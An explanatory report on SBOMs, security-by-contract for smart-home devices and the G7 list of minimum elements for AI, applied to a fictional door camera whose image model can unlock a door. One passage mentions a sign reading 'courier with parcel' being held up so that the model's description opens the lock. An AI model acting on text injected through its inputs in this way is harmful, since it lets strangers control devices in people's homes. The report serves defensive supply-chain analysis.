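# Security contracts and software bills of materials for AI models built into products

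## An AI model as a part of a product

A connected product such as a thermostat or a door camera contains software from many firms, and its buyer sees almost none of it. Two tools are designed to make that software more transparent. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable, nested list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. A security contract is a machine-readable statement of a component's security-relevant behaviour, such as which servers it will contact or which other devices it will command. A network can compare that statement with its policy on acceptable behaviour, then admit or refuse the device.

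Security contracts and software bills of materials were developed for ordinary code. Products now also contain AI models that someone else trained, which are harder to identify exactly and whose behaviour is much harder to predict. It is therefore unclear whether these tools still work, and who in the supply chain is responsible for behaviour that nobody promised.

### Pretrained models and the two ways in

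A pretrained model is one that one party has trained and others reuse. During training, a program runs the model on a large set of examples and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to those in the examples. After that, the weights determine what the model outputs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an open project under the standards body OASIS, stresses that what a model has learned is spread across all its weights. No single line in the model's file makes it recognise a courier, for example.

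The same paper describes three stages in the life of a typical large model: initial training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model by changing its weights), and deployment. Different teams usually handle the stages and pass the weights along as large files. Once deployed, either the model runs on the product's own chip, with its weights stored in the product, or it stays on its supplier's servers and the product reaches it over a network. The second arrangement is usually called a hosted model.

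Whether a manufacturer has a model's weights or uses a hosted model affects how well it can know what it bought. A manufacturer with the weights can test them, keep them unchanged for years, and confirm that every unit carries the same model by computing a hash, a short value that changes if the file changes. With a hosted model, the manufacturer has only an address where it sends data and gets answers, and the supplier can replace the model behind that address overnight. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, note that language models often change without clear change logs, and sometimes silently.

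### A door camera

In a fictional example, a model developer publishes an open-weight model that describes images in words, meaning anyone may download the weights. A supplier of camera parts downloads them, fine-tunes the model on pictures of porches and parcels, and compresses it by storing each weight with less precision so that the file fits on a cheap chip. A manufacturer, called the integrator because it builds the model into a product, buys the compressed model and puts it in a door camera. The camera sends written alerts to a phone ("courier at the door with a parcel") and can signal the front-door lock to open. A household buys the camera and installs it without reading the documentation.

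In a variant of the product, the model runs on the supplier's servers, and the camera stores no weights. The camera uploads each picture, and the model writes the description.

The weights change twice between the developer's release and the household, so any tests the developer ran were on a different file. Suppose the camera describes a stranger in an orange jacket as a courier, and the lock opens. The developer offered a model that describes images, without knowing about the lock. The supplier sold a smaller file that did well on the supplier's own porch pictures. The manufacturer wrote the rule that opens the lock based on the description, and that rule worked as written. The Coalition for Secure AI observes that having so many parties involved makes it harder to determine who is responsible when something fails, and this is already true of the camera, which involves only three firms.

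### What an SBOM is for

Manufacturers kept parts lists long before software existed. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*, trace the practice to First World War engineering drawings that listed the components of weapons. For software, the SPDX format appeared in 2011 to record packages, versions and licences, and CycloneDX followed in 2018 with a greater focus on vulnerabilities. In May 2021, a US executive order on cybersecurity directed the Commerce Department to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM).

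The department's answer, two months later, was NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), named after the telecommunications agency that had been working on the subject since 2018. It sets seven data fields for each component:

- supplier name
- component name
- version
- other unique identifiers
- dependency relationship (this component is included in that one)
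- author of the SBOM data
- timestamp

Each component should have its own SBOM, so the SBOMs form a tree. Most of the fields exist to identify a component well enough that software can look it up elsewhere, especially in a database of known vulnerabilities.

Manufacturers mainly use SBOMs to find and repair products that contain a vulnerable library. When someone discovers a vulnerability and publishes the library's name and affected versions, a manufacturer can search its SBOMs for every product that contains one of those versions, even where the library is nested inside another component. Without SBOMs, its staff would have to inspect each product.

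In December 2021 many organisations had to find out where their systems used Log4j, a free library that records what a program is doing. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages. A feature that its volunteers added in 2013 turned out to let an attacker run code on a machine by getting the right text into a log message. Five days after the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, written by a US panel of officials and industry experts, says that response teams often could not find where the vulnerable code was in their own systems. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on the response.

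Log4j, which people often cite as the case for SBOMs, is a good argument for needing them but no evidence that they worked. The Cyber Safety Review Board talked to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find Log4j. NTIA's minimum elements for SBOMs were only five months old at the time, and the board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions and missing version information. NTIA had warned in the document that SBOMs would not solve all software security problems, and the document created no new federal requirements. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced it with a longer set of fields, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

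None of the seven fields describes what a component does. This hardly matters for a library, because the vulnerability database supplies that information and the SBOM only has to identify the library. The door camera's model also needs a separate source for this information. Once someone has found and published that this version of the model mistakes orange jackets for couriers, the manufacturer can use an SBOM to find every affected camera, but the SBOM does not help anyone discover the fault.

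### Two things called a contract

The security contract states behaviour, but the term can be confusing because "contract" also has its everyday legal sense. CISA uses the legal sense when it advises organisations to cover SBOM practices in any contract under which they ask for or provide SBOMs. A clearer name for the legal kind is "supply agreement", meaning an agreement between supplier and buyer, including licences and terms of service.

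For the door camera, a security contract might list the one update server that the camera contacts and limit the commands it may send to the lock. The supply agreement between the supplier and the manufacturer might fix a price, five years of updates and a cap on damages. A home router that holds and enforces the security contract can immediately block the camera from connecting to any other server. If the updates stop after two years, the router can't help, and the manufacturer has to rely on legal remedies under the supply agreement. The two documents also need not agree. A supplier can state in the security contract that its component never contacts a third party, yet disclaim all liability in the supply agreement for what happens if it does.

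### Why a model's behaviour is not fully specified

Both kinds of contract depend on somebody being able to write down the behaviour. A traditional specification determines whether the output is correct for any given input. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, explain what a model lacks by comparing tax software with a system that writes captions for images, which is close to the camera's task. Tax software that gets a single valid return wrong has a bug, even if 98 per cent of its returns are correct. For captions there is no such specification, only examples of good ones and people who judge new ones and do not always agree. Developers use machine learning for such tasks because nobody could write the rules.

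ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements and can verify each refinement against them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) illustrates the difficulty of meeting this assumption with the question "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A training set can't replace a specification, because it covers only the inputs it contains, while a specification covers a potentially infinite set. Writing a formal specification is also difficult. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines one as a precise, mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do, and notes that good ones are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has succeeded.

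The gap also makes it hard to assign blame for errors, which matters once there is a supply chain. The captioning system that Kästner and colleagues discuss has three learned parts. A detector lists the objects in a picture, a language model turns the list into candidate sentences, and a ranker picks one. For one picture, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had produced an odd sentence from it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence. In another case, researchers corrected the detector's output by hand and the caption got worse, because it now described a person holding a teddy bear that was on a keyboard. Errors in tax software are easier to trace because one can check each module against its own inputs and find the one that erred.

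Most ordinary software has no full specification, as Kästner and colleagues admit; its documentation is informal, partial or absent. Log4j did something for eight years that its maintainers never intended. But engineers can in principle write a specification when a dispute arises, and once they saw the Log4j behaviour they could agree that it was a fault, find the code and change it. Nobody can do the same for "describes visitors correctly". A buyer of the camera's model expects some wrong descriptions, and a single one proves little about whether the model is defective.

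"Not fully specified" therefore means only that no document states, for every input, what the model should output. The supplier can still make narrower statements, such as that the model's output never exceeds 200 characters, that the program running it opens no network connection, or that the model scored 96 per cent on a named set of porch pictures. Ordinary code around the model can enforce the first two. The score is an average over those particular pictures, so it does not establish whether the model will be right about the next visitor.

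Some developers of large language models publish long documents on how their models should behave, and integrators add written instructions, called prompts. These help, but they fall well short of a specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of such documents in which twelve leading models were given over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. It reports that the documents contain contradictory principles, ambiguous wording and too little detail to tell better answers from worse ones. The models violated the documents 5 to 13 times more often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another.

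Prompts also leave requirements unstated, and Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet them anyway. For each of three tasks, including travel advice, they drew up 20 plausible requirements and wrote prompts that stated only ten. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. The share fell to 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about bad weather. The camera's most important requirements are probably conditional too, since they concern rare visitors rather than daily parcels.

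The models' unrequested behaviour was also fragile. When a new version replaced an old one, performance on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 per cent, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance dropped by up to 19 per cent as the list grew. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones met more of the unstated requirements, so current rates are likely better. They were also general language models, not small compressed ones that describe images. But better models do not remove one cause of the fragility, which is that developers have little reason to preserve unrequested behaviour from one version to the next.

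### Four questions

For any part in any product, a buyer, a regulator or a court can ask the same things:

1. Which component is this?
2. What has someone promised that it will do, and will not do?
3. How can a buyer check?
4. Who must act or pay if the promise is missing or broken?

A name and a version number are enough to identify Log4j. A useful identification of the camera's model has to cover the developer's original, the supplier's fine-tuning and the compression. In the hosted variant, it also has to stay accurate for a model that may change next week. The promise about the model could be a rule about network connections, a test score or nothing at all. Checking could mean comparing a hash, which shows that the file is the right one, or running tests, which show only how the model behaved on the pictures included in them.

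If a model connected to a door lock mistakes a stranger in an orange jacket for a courier and opens the door, the household may have no written promise to rely on. The manufacturer may have connected the model to the lock even though no one in the supply chain had promised that it could tell the two apart. If someone had made that promise and broken it, the household could at least base its argument on the text.

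## Security contracts for smart-home devices, tried on a camera with an AI model

Security-by-contract began as a way to control the applications people download to their phones. In the 2000s, phones started to run Java programs that could open internet connections and send text messages. Martinelli, Massacci and colleagues, writing in the magazine *ERCIM News*, count both among the expensive or dangerous things a program can do. A digital signature on such a program proved who had issued it but not what it would do. In *Security-by-Contract* (2007), Dragoni, Massacci, Naliuka and Siahaan proposed that the signature should also bind the code to a contract. The phone could then compare that contract with its owner's policy before running the program.

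*Security by Contract on the .NET Platform* (Desmet, Joosen and colleagues, 2008) implemented the approach on Microsoft's software platform. *What the Heck Is This Application Doing?* (Dragoni, Massacci and colleagues, 2009) set out an architecture in which every download carries its contract. *ConSpec*, another early paper, describes a language for writing policies and notes that matching becomes undecidable if the language is too expressive, meaning that no algorithm can always give an answer. A contract language therefore has to leave out some behaviour if a machine is to do the matching.

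### Manufacturer Usage Descriptions

Connected devices already have a simpler standard of this kind. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), usually shortened to MUD, gives devices a way to signal what network access they need to function. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, published it as RFC 8520. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is drafting a further standard that builds on MUD.

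A MUD device stores only the web address of its manufacturer's file. A server on the local network downloads the file and turns it into access rules. According to the announcement *RFC 8520 on Manufacturer Usage Descriptions Released*, the file can name, for example, a domain for a cloud service, other devices from the same manufacturer, or the device's own controller.

For the door camera, a MUD file might list the update server and the lock. The network could then block all other connections, which would stop a hijacked camera from attacking websites. But the file describes only connections, so it can't distinguish a request for the lock's battery level from a request to open the lock if both use the same connection. It also doesn't describe who can influence the camera.

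Giaretta, Dragoni and Massacci (2019) similarly object in *IoT Security Configurability with Security-by-Contract* that MUD covers little more than protocols and reachable hosts, that a device without internet access cannot fetch its file and so cannot join, and that the standard leaves unclear how to compare a file with the network's own policy. They propose using security-by-contract in the home instead.

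### Rules, contracts and policies

In this design, each device carries a contract, and a fog node, which is a trusted computer inside the local network, stores the policy and can monitor traffic. When a device tries to join, the fog node reads its contract, runs an algorithm to match it against the policy, and accepts or refuses the device. It repeats this check whenever the device's software or contract changes. The running example is a real Swedish smart home with motion sensors, a Philips lamp, an Amazon Echo speaker, a humanoid robot, and plans for a D-Link camera outside the door.

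A contract consists of rules, and each rule has five fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Device | Manufacturer and device name, such as `Philips.HueWhite` |
| Domain | Where the rule applies: `LAN` for the local network, `*` for anywhere |
| Shares | The devices that may use the services in this rule; `*.*` means any device |
| Provides | The services that the device offers |
| Requires | The services of other devices that this device uses |

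A contract sets rules for one device. A policy combines the contracts of every device already on the network with any rules the administrator adds. The manufacturer should write the contract, because it knows the product. Policies could come from the administrator, a security company or a consumer organisation.

Two conditions weed out badly written rules. A rule is *well formed* if it names somebody in Shares whenever it offers something in Provides. A rule is *core* if no other rule for the same device and domain restricts it. Rule R′ restricts rule R when all of these hold:

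- R′[Shares] is not empty
- R′[Shares] ⊆ R[Shares]
- R′[Provides] ⊆ R[Provides]

In other words, the other rule already covers every service R′ offers and every device R′ offers them to. Suppose one rule for the Philips lamp offers on/off, brightness and colour to Philips devices, and another offers on/off and brightness to all devices. Both rules are core, because the first offers more services and the second covers more devices. If the manufacturer cuts the first rule down to on/off, that rule now restricts the second, and the contract contradicts itself. A contract is *consistent* if all its rules are well formed and core.

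Administrators can use this to ban devices. In one example, the administrator of a Federal Reserve building sets a rule under which an Amazon Echo shares with everyone and provides nothing. An employee then plugs in an Echo whose contract offers voice input to everyone. The administrator's rule restricts that offer, so the Echo's rule is not core and the fog node rejects the device.

### Forbidden information flow

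The remaining check looks at pairs of devices, and it is the one that matters for the camera. For devices A and B it has three steps:

1. A communicates directly with B if some rule of A requires a service that some rule of B provides: R_A[Requires] ∩ R_B[Provides] ≠ ∅.
2. The communication is allowed if, for every such pair of rules, A appears in R_B[Shares].
3. An allowed communication contains a forbidden information flow if, for at least one such pair, R_A[Shares] ⊈ R_B[Shares].

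The third step detects bridges, where A uses B's service and the same rule opens A to a device that B does not share with. That device could get B's data through A or send commands through A to B. The definition covers both dangers because it compares lists of devices, regardless of which way the data moves.

A policy is consistent if every rule is well formed and core, and no pair of devices has a forbidden flow in either direction. To match a new device's contract against the policy, the fog node adds the contract to the policy and accepts the device if and only if the enlarged policy is still consistent.

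It is safer to implement this from the definitions than from the pseudo-code. Giaretta and colleagues' pseudo-code for the third step (Algorithm 6) appears to reverse the condition, reporting a forbidden flow when A's list fits inside B's instead of when it doesn't. This is probably a misprint, since their worked examples follow the definition (Definition 13).

One of those examples is a burglar alarm in which a window sensor signals a hub when the window opens, and the hub alerts the resident. The hub gets its power through a smart plug that acts on Bluetooth messages from anyone. Each device has one rule, and all three rules apply on the local network.

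| Device | Provides | Shares with | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window sensor | OpenClose | the hub | nothing |
| Hub | OnOff | the plug | the sensor's OpenClose |
| Smart plug | all its services | any device | the hub's OnOff |

The hub requires OpenClose, which the sensor provides, so the two communicate directly. The hub is on the sensor's Shares list, so the communication is allowed. But the hub shares with the plug and the sensor does not ({Plug} ⊈ {Hub}). This is a forbidden flow, which makes the policy inconsistent.

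The definition also covers a second flow, which the paper does not mention. The plug requires the hub's OnOff service and shares with everyone, while the hub shares only with the plug. An intruder would use this flow, by telling the plug to cut the power. The paper later gives a corrected policy, which it labels consistent, in which the sensor also shares with the plug. This removes the first flow but not the second, so the corrected policy still fails by the paper's own definition. Three experts missed this in a policy of three rules, so a program should check such policies.

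### The door camera's contract

The plug is a useful precedent for the camera because it accepts commands from anyone and controls a device that should not accept them from just anyone. The Echo is also a useful precedent. Its contract treats the microphone as a service called VocalInput, which anyone can use, and gives the domain as "anywhere" if people can shout through an open window. By the same reasoning, the camera's lens is a service that anyone in the street can use by walking past.

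Leaving out updates and phone alerts, the contracts for the fictional camera and lock might look like this:

| | Camera | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Device | `CamCo.DoorCam` | `LockCo.FrontLock` |
| Domain | `*` | `LAN` |
| Shares | `*.*` | `CamCo.DoorCam`, `PhoneCo.OwnerPhone` |
| Provides | `ImageInput` | `Open` |
| Requires | `LockCo.FrontLock.Open` | – |

The household plugs in the camera when the lock is already on the network. Both rules are well formed, and both are core because they concern different devices. The camera requires Open, the lock provides it, and the lock lists the camera, so the communication is allowed. The fog node then compares the Shares lists. The camera shares with everyone but the lock shares with only two devices, so the camera's list includes devices that the lock's does not. The fog node therefore finds a forbidden flow and refuses the camera.

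This is a good result. Somebody could hold up a sign reading "courier with parcel", hoping that the model copies the words into its description. The framework doesn't represent signs or models that read them, but it still finds the path from the street through the camera to the lock before the camera has recorded any visitors.

The result is also blunt, because even a camera whose model never made a mistake would be refused. The household could make the policy consistent by having the lock share Open with everyone, but that would defeat the purpose of the lock. The manufacturer could shorten the camera's Shares list, but the list would then be false, because anyone's image can fall on the lens.

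Under the definitions, the household has one sensible option, which is to remove the camera from the lock's list. The communication is then no longer allowed, and matching succeeds because step 3 applies only to allowed communications. The camera joins the network and sends its alerts, but the lock rejects any request from the camera to open.

### The same camera in two rules

The manufacturer can also describe the camera with two rules. The first provides ImageInput to everyone and requires nothing. The second requires the lock's Open service and provides nothing, so its Shares field can be empty.

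The check no longer flags a problem. Step 1 excludes the image rule because that rule requires nothing. The unlock rule passes step 2 because the lock lists the camera, and step 3 doesn't flag it because its Shares list is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. Both rules are also well formed and core, so the fog node accepts the camera even though the same picture still opens the same door.

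An honest manufacturer could also write the contract this way. Each rule has only one domain, so a careful engineer has to write two rules to record that images come from anywhere while unlock commands stay inside the home. The 2019 paper includes an early example that the engineer could copy, in which the D-Link camera turns on a lamp when its motion sensor detects movement. Giaretta and colleagues write this as a rule with an empty Shares field and do not list the movement as a service, even though anyone can trigger the sensor by moving in front of the camera.

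Their follow-up, *S×C4IoT* (Giaretta, Dragoni and Massacci, 2021), shows that separate rules can fail to prevent a leak if a device doesn't keep the functions they cover isolated. In its example, a smart button takes snapshots from a camera under one rule and sends its operating status to storage outside the home under another. The button's software is assumed to keep the two functions completely isolated, but malware breaks the isolation and hides a snapshot in the status data. Every message still complies with the contracts, and the paper states that the framework cannot detect the leak.

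Isolation held for the button until the attack, but it is false for the door camera from the start, because the product's purpose is to turn images into unlock decisions. Yet the definitions don't require the manufacturer to show that functions in separate rules are actually separate.

One possible fix is to pool the Shares lists of all a device's rules before making the comparison. This would catch the two-rule camera, but it would also reject devices whose functions are unrelated, such as a camera that unlocks the door by fingerprint and offers an outdoor temperature reading to everyone. It would also miss cases where the manufacturer left ImageInput out of the contract, because the check depends on the contract describing the device accurately.

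### What the contract has no field for

Suppose the fog node has accepted the two-rule camera, the model mistakes the stranger in the orange jacket for a courier, and the camera sends Open. There are no grounds for the fog node to intervene, because a listed device is using a listed service.

The framework identifies a service only by its name. The rule has no field for whether ImageInput leads to correct descriptions or when the camera should call Open. *S×C4IoT* excludes such faults, giving the example of malware that alters a temperature sensor's readings while the sensor otherwise behaves as expected. The same reasoning applies to a model that makes mistakes without being tampered with.

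Other gaps have nothing to do with AI. The paper describes a lock whose software opens it only after 8 p.m., a condition the contracts cannot express. In another case, an attacker takes over the alarm hub and sends the window sensor hundreds of commands, all of which the contracts permit. The paper suggests more expressive contracts, which would help somewhat with the camera. A fog node with a clock and a counter could enforce "no unlocking at night" or "at most two unlocks a day", which would limit the damage a wrong description can do.

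The condition "open only for couriers" is different because the fog node would have to determine whether the picture shows a courier. It would need its own image model, which would be no better specified than the camera's. Run-time contracts for language models are an attempt to go further by checking outputs as the model produces them.

### Proof of compliance

So far, the fog node has not checked that the device's code complies with its contract. Security-by-contract addresses this by building on the 2007 idea of binding code to contract. *Security-by-contract for the future internet* (Massacci and Siahaan, 2009) proposes that developers verify compliance while writing the software and that the platform check it at deployment, possibly with monitoring built into the program as a further guarantee.

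For connected devices, *S×C4IoT* relies on a proof of compliance modelled on proof-carrying code, a technique that George Necula and Peter Lee published in the 1990s. The manufacturer applies static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and generates a formal proof that the software has the properties in the contract. The fog node can check this proof because checking is easy, even though creating the proof is hard. The manufacturer then signs the software, the contract and the proof as one package.

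If an attacker changes just one of the three, they no longer match, and the fog node refuses the device when it tries to join. If the change comes after the device has joined, the fog node detects it only when the device violates its contract. According to the 2019 paper, one attack always succeeds. If someone forges the whole package, including the signature, and the device stays within the policy, the fog node cannot distinguish the forgery from a legitimate update.

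The signature also helps establish who is responsible for the product, because the manufacturer cannot later deny having signed the contract. But the contract describes the camera as a single unit. It does not mention the supplier who compressed the model or the developer who trained it, and neither of them signs anything.

Part of this scheme could work for a device that contains a model. The program that loads the weights and combines them with the pixels is ordinary code, and an analyst could in principle prove that it contacts only the update server, whatever the values of the weights. An attempt to prove that images have no influence on the unlock command would fail, which would show that the two-rule contract is misleading. The framework would first have to require such a proof, and it currently does not.

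The approach does not extend to the model's weights. A proof needs a formal statement to prove, and nobody has one for what makes a description of a visitor correct. Even a narrow promise, such as "never writes 'courier' for someone without a parcel", would require a definition of a parcel in terms of pixels. Static analysis also relies heavily on tracing a program's branches and conditions. The camera's model performs much the same arithmetic for a courier and for a burglar, so there is little for the analysis to trace.

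The framework also requires a new proof after every software change, so the supplier's fine-tuning and compression would each invalidate any proof the developer had made. The manufacturer can realistically attach only a signature and a set of test results to the weights.

In the hosted variant, the proof would not cover the model. The contract could list the supplier's server under Requires, so the household would at least know that its pictures leave the home. But the supplier could later replace the model, and the camera's software, contract and proof would still match.

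### Devices that arrive without a contract

No manufacturer is obliged to write these contracts, so the framework must also handle devices without them. The 2019 paper suggests running such a device in isolation and deriving a contract from its traffic, as other researchers had done to produce MUD files, but warns that the result may be incomplete. The omissions could be serious if the device contains an AI model. For example, a recording of the door camera's traffic would contain an unlock command only if the model classified someone as a courier during the recording.

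*S×C4IoT* reports two other methods. The first converts MUD files into contracts by treating each local port (a numbered channel for network traffic) as a service that the device provides and each remote port as one that it requires. The paper applies this method to 28 files. For a Ring doorbell, the listed device most similar to the door camera, the method produced six port numbers and a count of internet domains (four). The paper concludes that MUD files do not contain enough information for a complete contract.

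The paper's fallback is to identify the type of device and apply a standard contract for that type. A classifier does this using text from the MUD file and search-engine results about the product. It identified 96 per cent of 24 consumer devices correctly, and 88 per cent with added categories for industrial equipment. The listed errors include the Dropcam, a home camera classified as an environment monitor. If a household's standard contract for cameras forbade internet access, as in one of the paper's examples, the restriction would not have applied to the Dropcam.

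### The 2021 prototype and its limits

The same paper describes a working version of the framework, written in Java with simulated devices. It passed all 62 of its unit tests, which covered malformed rules, contradictory contracts and illegal exchanges of information. But the devices had no real software, and a yes-or-no flag stood in for the proof of compliance. The paper calls this a fair simplification because earlier research had shown that code can carry proofs. The prototype therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to produce the proofs for a commercial camera.

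They did measure how long it takes to send and match contracts. They sent 28,800 messages between pairs of simulated devices, with contracts of 1 to 64 rules. At 64 rules, the average delivery time rose from about 2.5 to 28.9 milliseconds. Most of the increase came from the message-passing software, which behaved erratically with messages above 8 kilobytes. Matching added only about 7 milliseconds. The work of matching grows with the number of rules in the contract multiplied by the number in the policy.

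The contracts also take up little storage. A contract with one rule took 379 bytes and one with eight rules took 3,069. The larger one would fill 9.4 per cent of the memory on the smallest Arduino board, a type of hobbyist circuit board that often runs motion sensors, but only 0.04 per cent of the memory in the D-Link camera. Storage should therefore not be a problem for a device with room for an image model. The paper does not estimate the size of the proof, which it says might make the scheme impractical for very small devices. It also does not measure energy use, and it notes that an attacker could drain a device's battery by triggering repeated checks from the fog node.

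The security claims also depend on strong assumptions. The 2021 threat model assumes that nobody can tamper with the fog node, intercept messages or steal the manufacturer's signing key. The 2019 paper had already called the fog node a likely target because it holds the whole network's policy.

Updates are another weakness, because the fog node accepts an update if the resulting policy is consistent, even when the update removes something people rely on. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer restricts a smart lock to the local network while the owner is out, and the owner comes home unable to open the door with a phone on mobile internet. The door camera's model, by contrast, could change while its contract stays the same. If the manufacturer signs a new package with a new model and the old contract, the fog node will let it through, even if the new model mistakes every orange jacket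 for a courier's.

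## The G7 inventory list for AI, filled in for one model

A security contract describes the door camera as a single unit, so a home network cannot use the contract to detect that someone has replaced the model inside. An inventory that lists the model as a component could at least record the change. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, a forum of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, which lists what such an inventory should contain.

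Italy's and Germany's agencies led the work on the G7 list. The list grew out of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper that proposed broad groups of entries, called clusters, and left the details for later. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* calls it a "Food for Thought" paper. Experts worked out the individual entries between August 2025 and February 2026, adding some clusters and removing others.

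The G7's minimum elements are voluntary, and the list states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. They supplement an ordinary SBOM, because an AI system is still software. A camera maker that follows the guidance would list its libraries as before and add entries for the model and its data. The Morgan Lewis law firm's note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the guidance could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act.

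### Seven clusters

The list has 50 elements in seven clusters. For the door camera, they would hold information like this:

| Cluster | Elements | Example for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the inventory, when, and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The camera's parts and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | The image model's name, producer, hash and limitations |
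| Dataset properties | 10 | Where the porch pictures came from and whether they show identifiable people |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The program that runs the model, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Filters on inputs, and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, response time |

The metadata cluster has an entry for how two components are related. One component can include another, as the camera's software includes the supplier's model, or derive largely from another, as the supplier's model derives from the developer's. Programmers also derive components in ordinary software when they copy a library and change it, but with pretrained models this is the normal way of working.

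### The thirteen entries for a model

The Models cluster mostly helps to identify a model. Sorted by what they tell a buyer, its entries look like this:

| What a buyer learns | Elements |
|---|---|
| Which model it is | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash value, hash algorithm |
| How its producers made it | Properties (such as architecture and size), training properties, the lineage part of the description |
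| How it behaves | The capabilities and limitations part of the description, input-output properties |
| Terms and further reading | Licence, external references |

Lineage means the models this one derives from and any known models that derive from it. The identifier is a key for looking up the model in databases. External references can point to a research paper or a model card, a document describing a model's purpose, training, test results and limits.

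The entries on behaviour are the weak part of the list. The input-output properties show that a picture goes in and text comes out, but not whether the text is right. The description can include known weaknesses in free text. The camera's supplier could write there that the model "often mistakes people in orange jackets for couriers", which the manufacturer needs to know, but writing "may make mistakes" would complete the entry just as well.

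None of the 50 elements is specifically for accuracy. The performance cluster covers security tests and operational figures such as uptime and response time. The supplier can use the dataset cluster to name the porch pictures on which it tested the model. To publish the model's 96 per cent score, it would have to put the figure in the description or link to a model card.

A program also can't easily evaluate free text. A network can compare a security contract with its own policy because both use the same fixed fields, but it can't check in the same way whether "less reliable at night" is acceptable for a camera that opens a door.

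### Alongside an ordinary SBOM

Shortly afterwards, in July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies increased the number of ordinary SBOM fields from NTIA's seven to 17. Eight describe components and nine describe the inventory itself. The additions include a component's hash and licence.

The new text covers AI software but adds nothing specific to AI. It says that the kind of information found in model cards may be useful, and refers readers to the G7 list for more. A manufacturer therefore has to combine the two documents, which don't fit together perfectly.

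CISA wants exactly one organisation named as the producer of each component, so that people can distinguish components with the same name. But the G7 list allows several producers for a model, such as the companies involved in initial training and in fine-tuning. The camera's model has two such companies. Under CISA's rule, the manufacturer would probably name the supplier and have to record the original developer elsewhere.

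The other concerns the weights. CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code, although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. Weights are numbers, so a manufacturer could argue that the exception covers them. CISA probably didn't intend this, since it counts AI systems as software components. The G7 list is clearer, because it gives the hash of the weights as an example of a model's hash.

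### Three records

The table below gives the main entries for three models. Kimi K2.5 is a real open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, released in January 2026 according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The other two are the fictional camera's model and its hosted variant. PartCo, the parts supplier, started from PictureWords, a model by the developer ModelCo. In each case, a manufacturer that builds the model into a product writes the record.

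| Element | Kimi K2.5 | PartCo's copy in the camera | PartCo's hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Kimi K2.5 | PorchWords | PorchWords Cloud |
| Version | K2.5 | 1.2 | Unknown |
| Timestamp | January 2026 | March 2026 | Unknown |
| Producer | Moonshot AI | ModelCo, PartCo | PartCo |
| Hash value | Computed from the downloaded weights | Computed from the compressed file | Unknown |
| Lineage | Known derivatives: Composer 2, Composer 2.5 | Derives from PictureWords | Unknown |
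| Limitations | From Moonshot's documentation | "Less reliable at night" | "May make mistakes" |
| Licence | Open weight | ModelCo's licence and PartCo's terms | PartCo's terms of service |

Only the limitations row concerns how the model behaves. The licence row sets out what the manufacturer may do with the model, and the other rows help identify it.

Anyone can download Kimi K2.5's weights and compute a hash. Two people could both follow the G7 list and still record different values, because it accepts a hash of the weights, the model file or other related files. They would need to note what they hashed.

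PartCo's copy has a different hash from PictureWords because fine-tuning and compression both changed the file. Suppose a researcher reports that PictureWords mistakes orange jackets for courier uniforms. A manufacturer that searches its inventories for the original's hash will find nothing, but it can trace the model to the camera through the lineage entry. The manufacturer then has to test PartCo's file, because the fine-tuning may have removed the fault or made it worse.

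The limitations entry raises a similar problem. If PartCo copied it from ModelCo's model card, it describes a file that isn't in the camera. The list has no separate entry for which version of the weights was tested.

In the hosted variant, the manufacturer has no model file to hash. Under both the G7 list and CISA's fields, an author without access to the file should enter the hash as unknown. PartCo could supply a hash, but the manufacturer would have no file to compare it with, and the value would be out of date as soon as PartCo replaced the model.

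CISA also asks authors to distinguish information they do not have from information they are withholding. This works less well when someone else is withholding the information. PartCo knows which model it started from, but if it won't tell the manufacturer, the manufacturer can truthfully write "unknown". A reader then can't tell whether PartCo withheld the information or nobody ever recorded it.

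Such gaps will be common. Many of the largest commercial model developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman and Leiserson propose keeping the entries anyway and marking the gaps explicitly, hoping this will shift norms towards disclosure.

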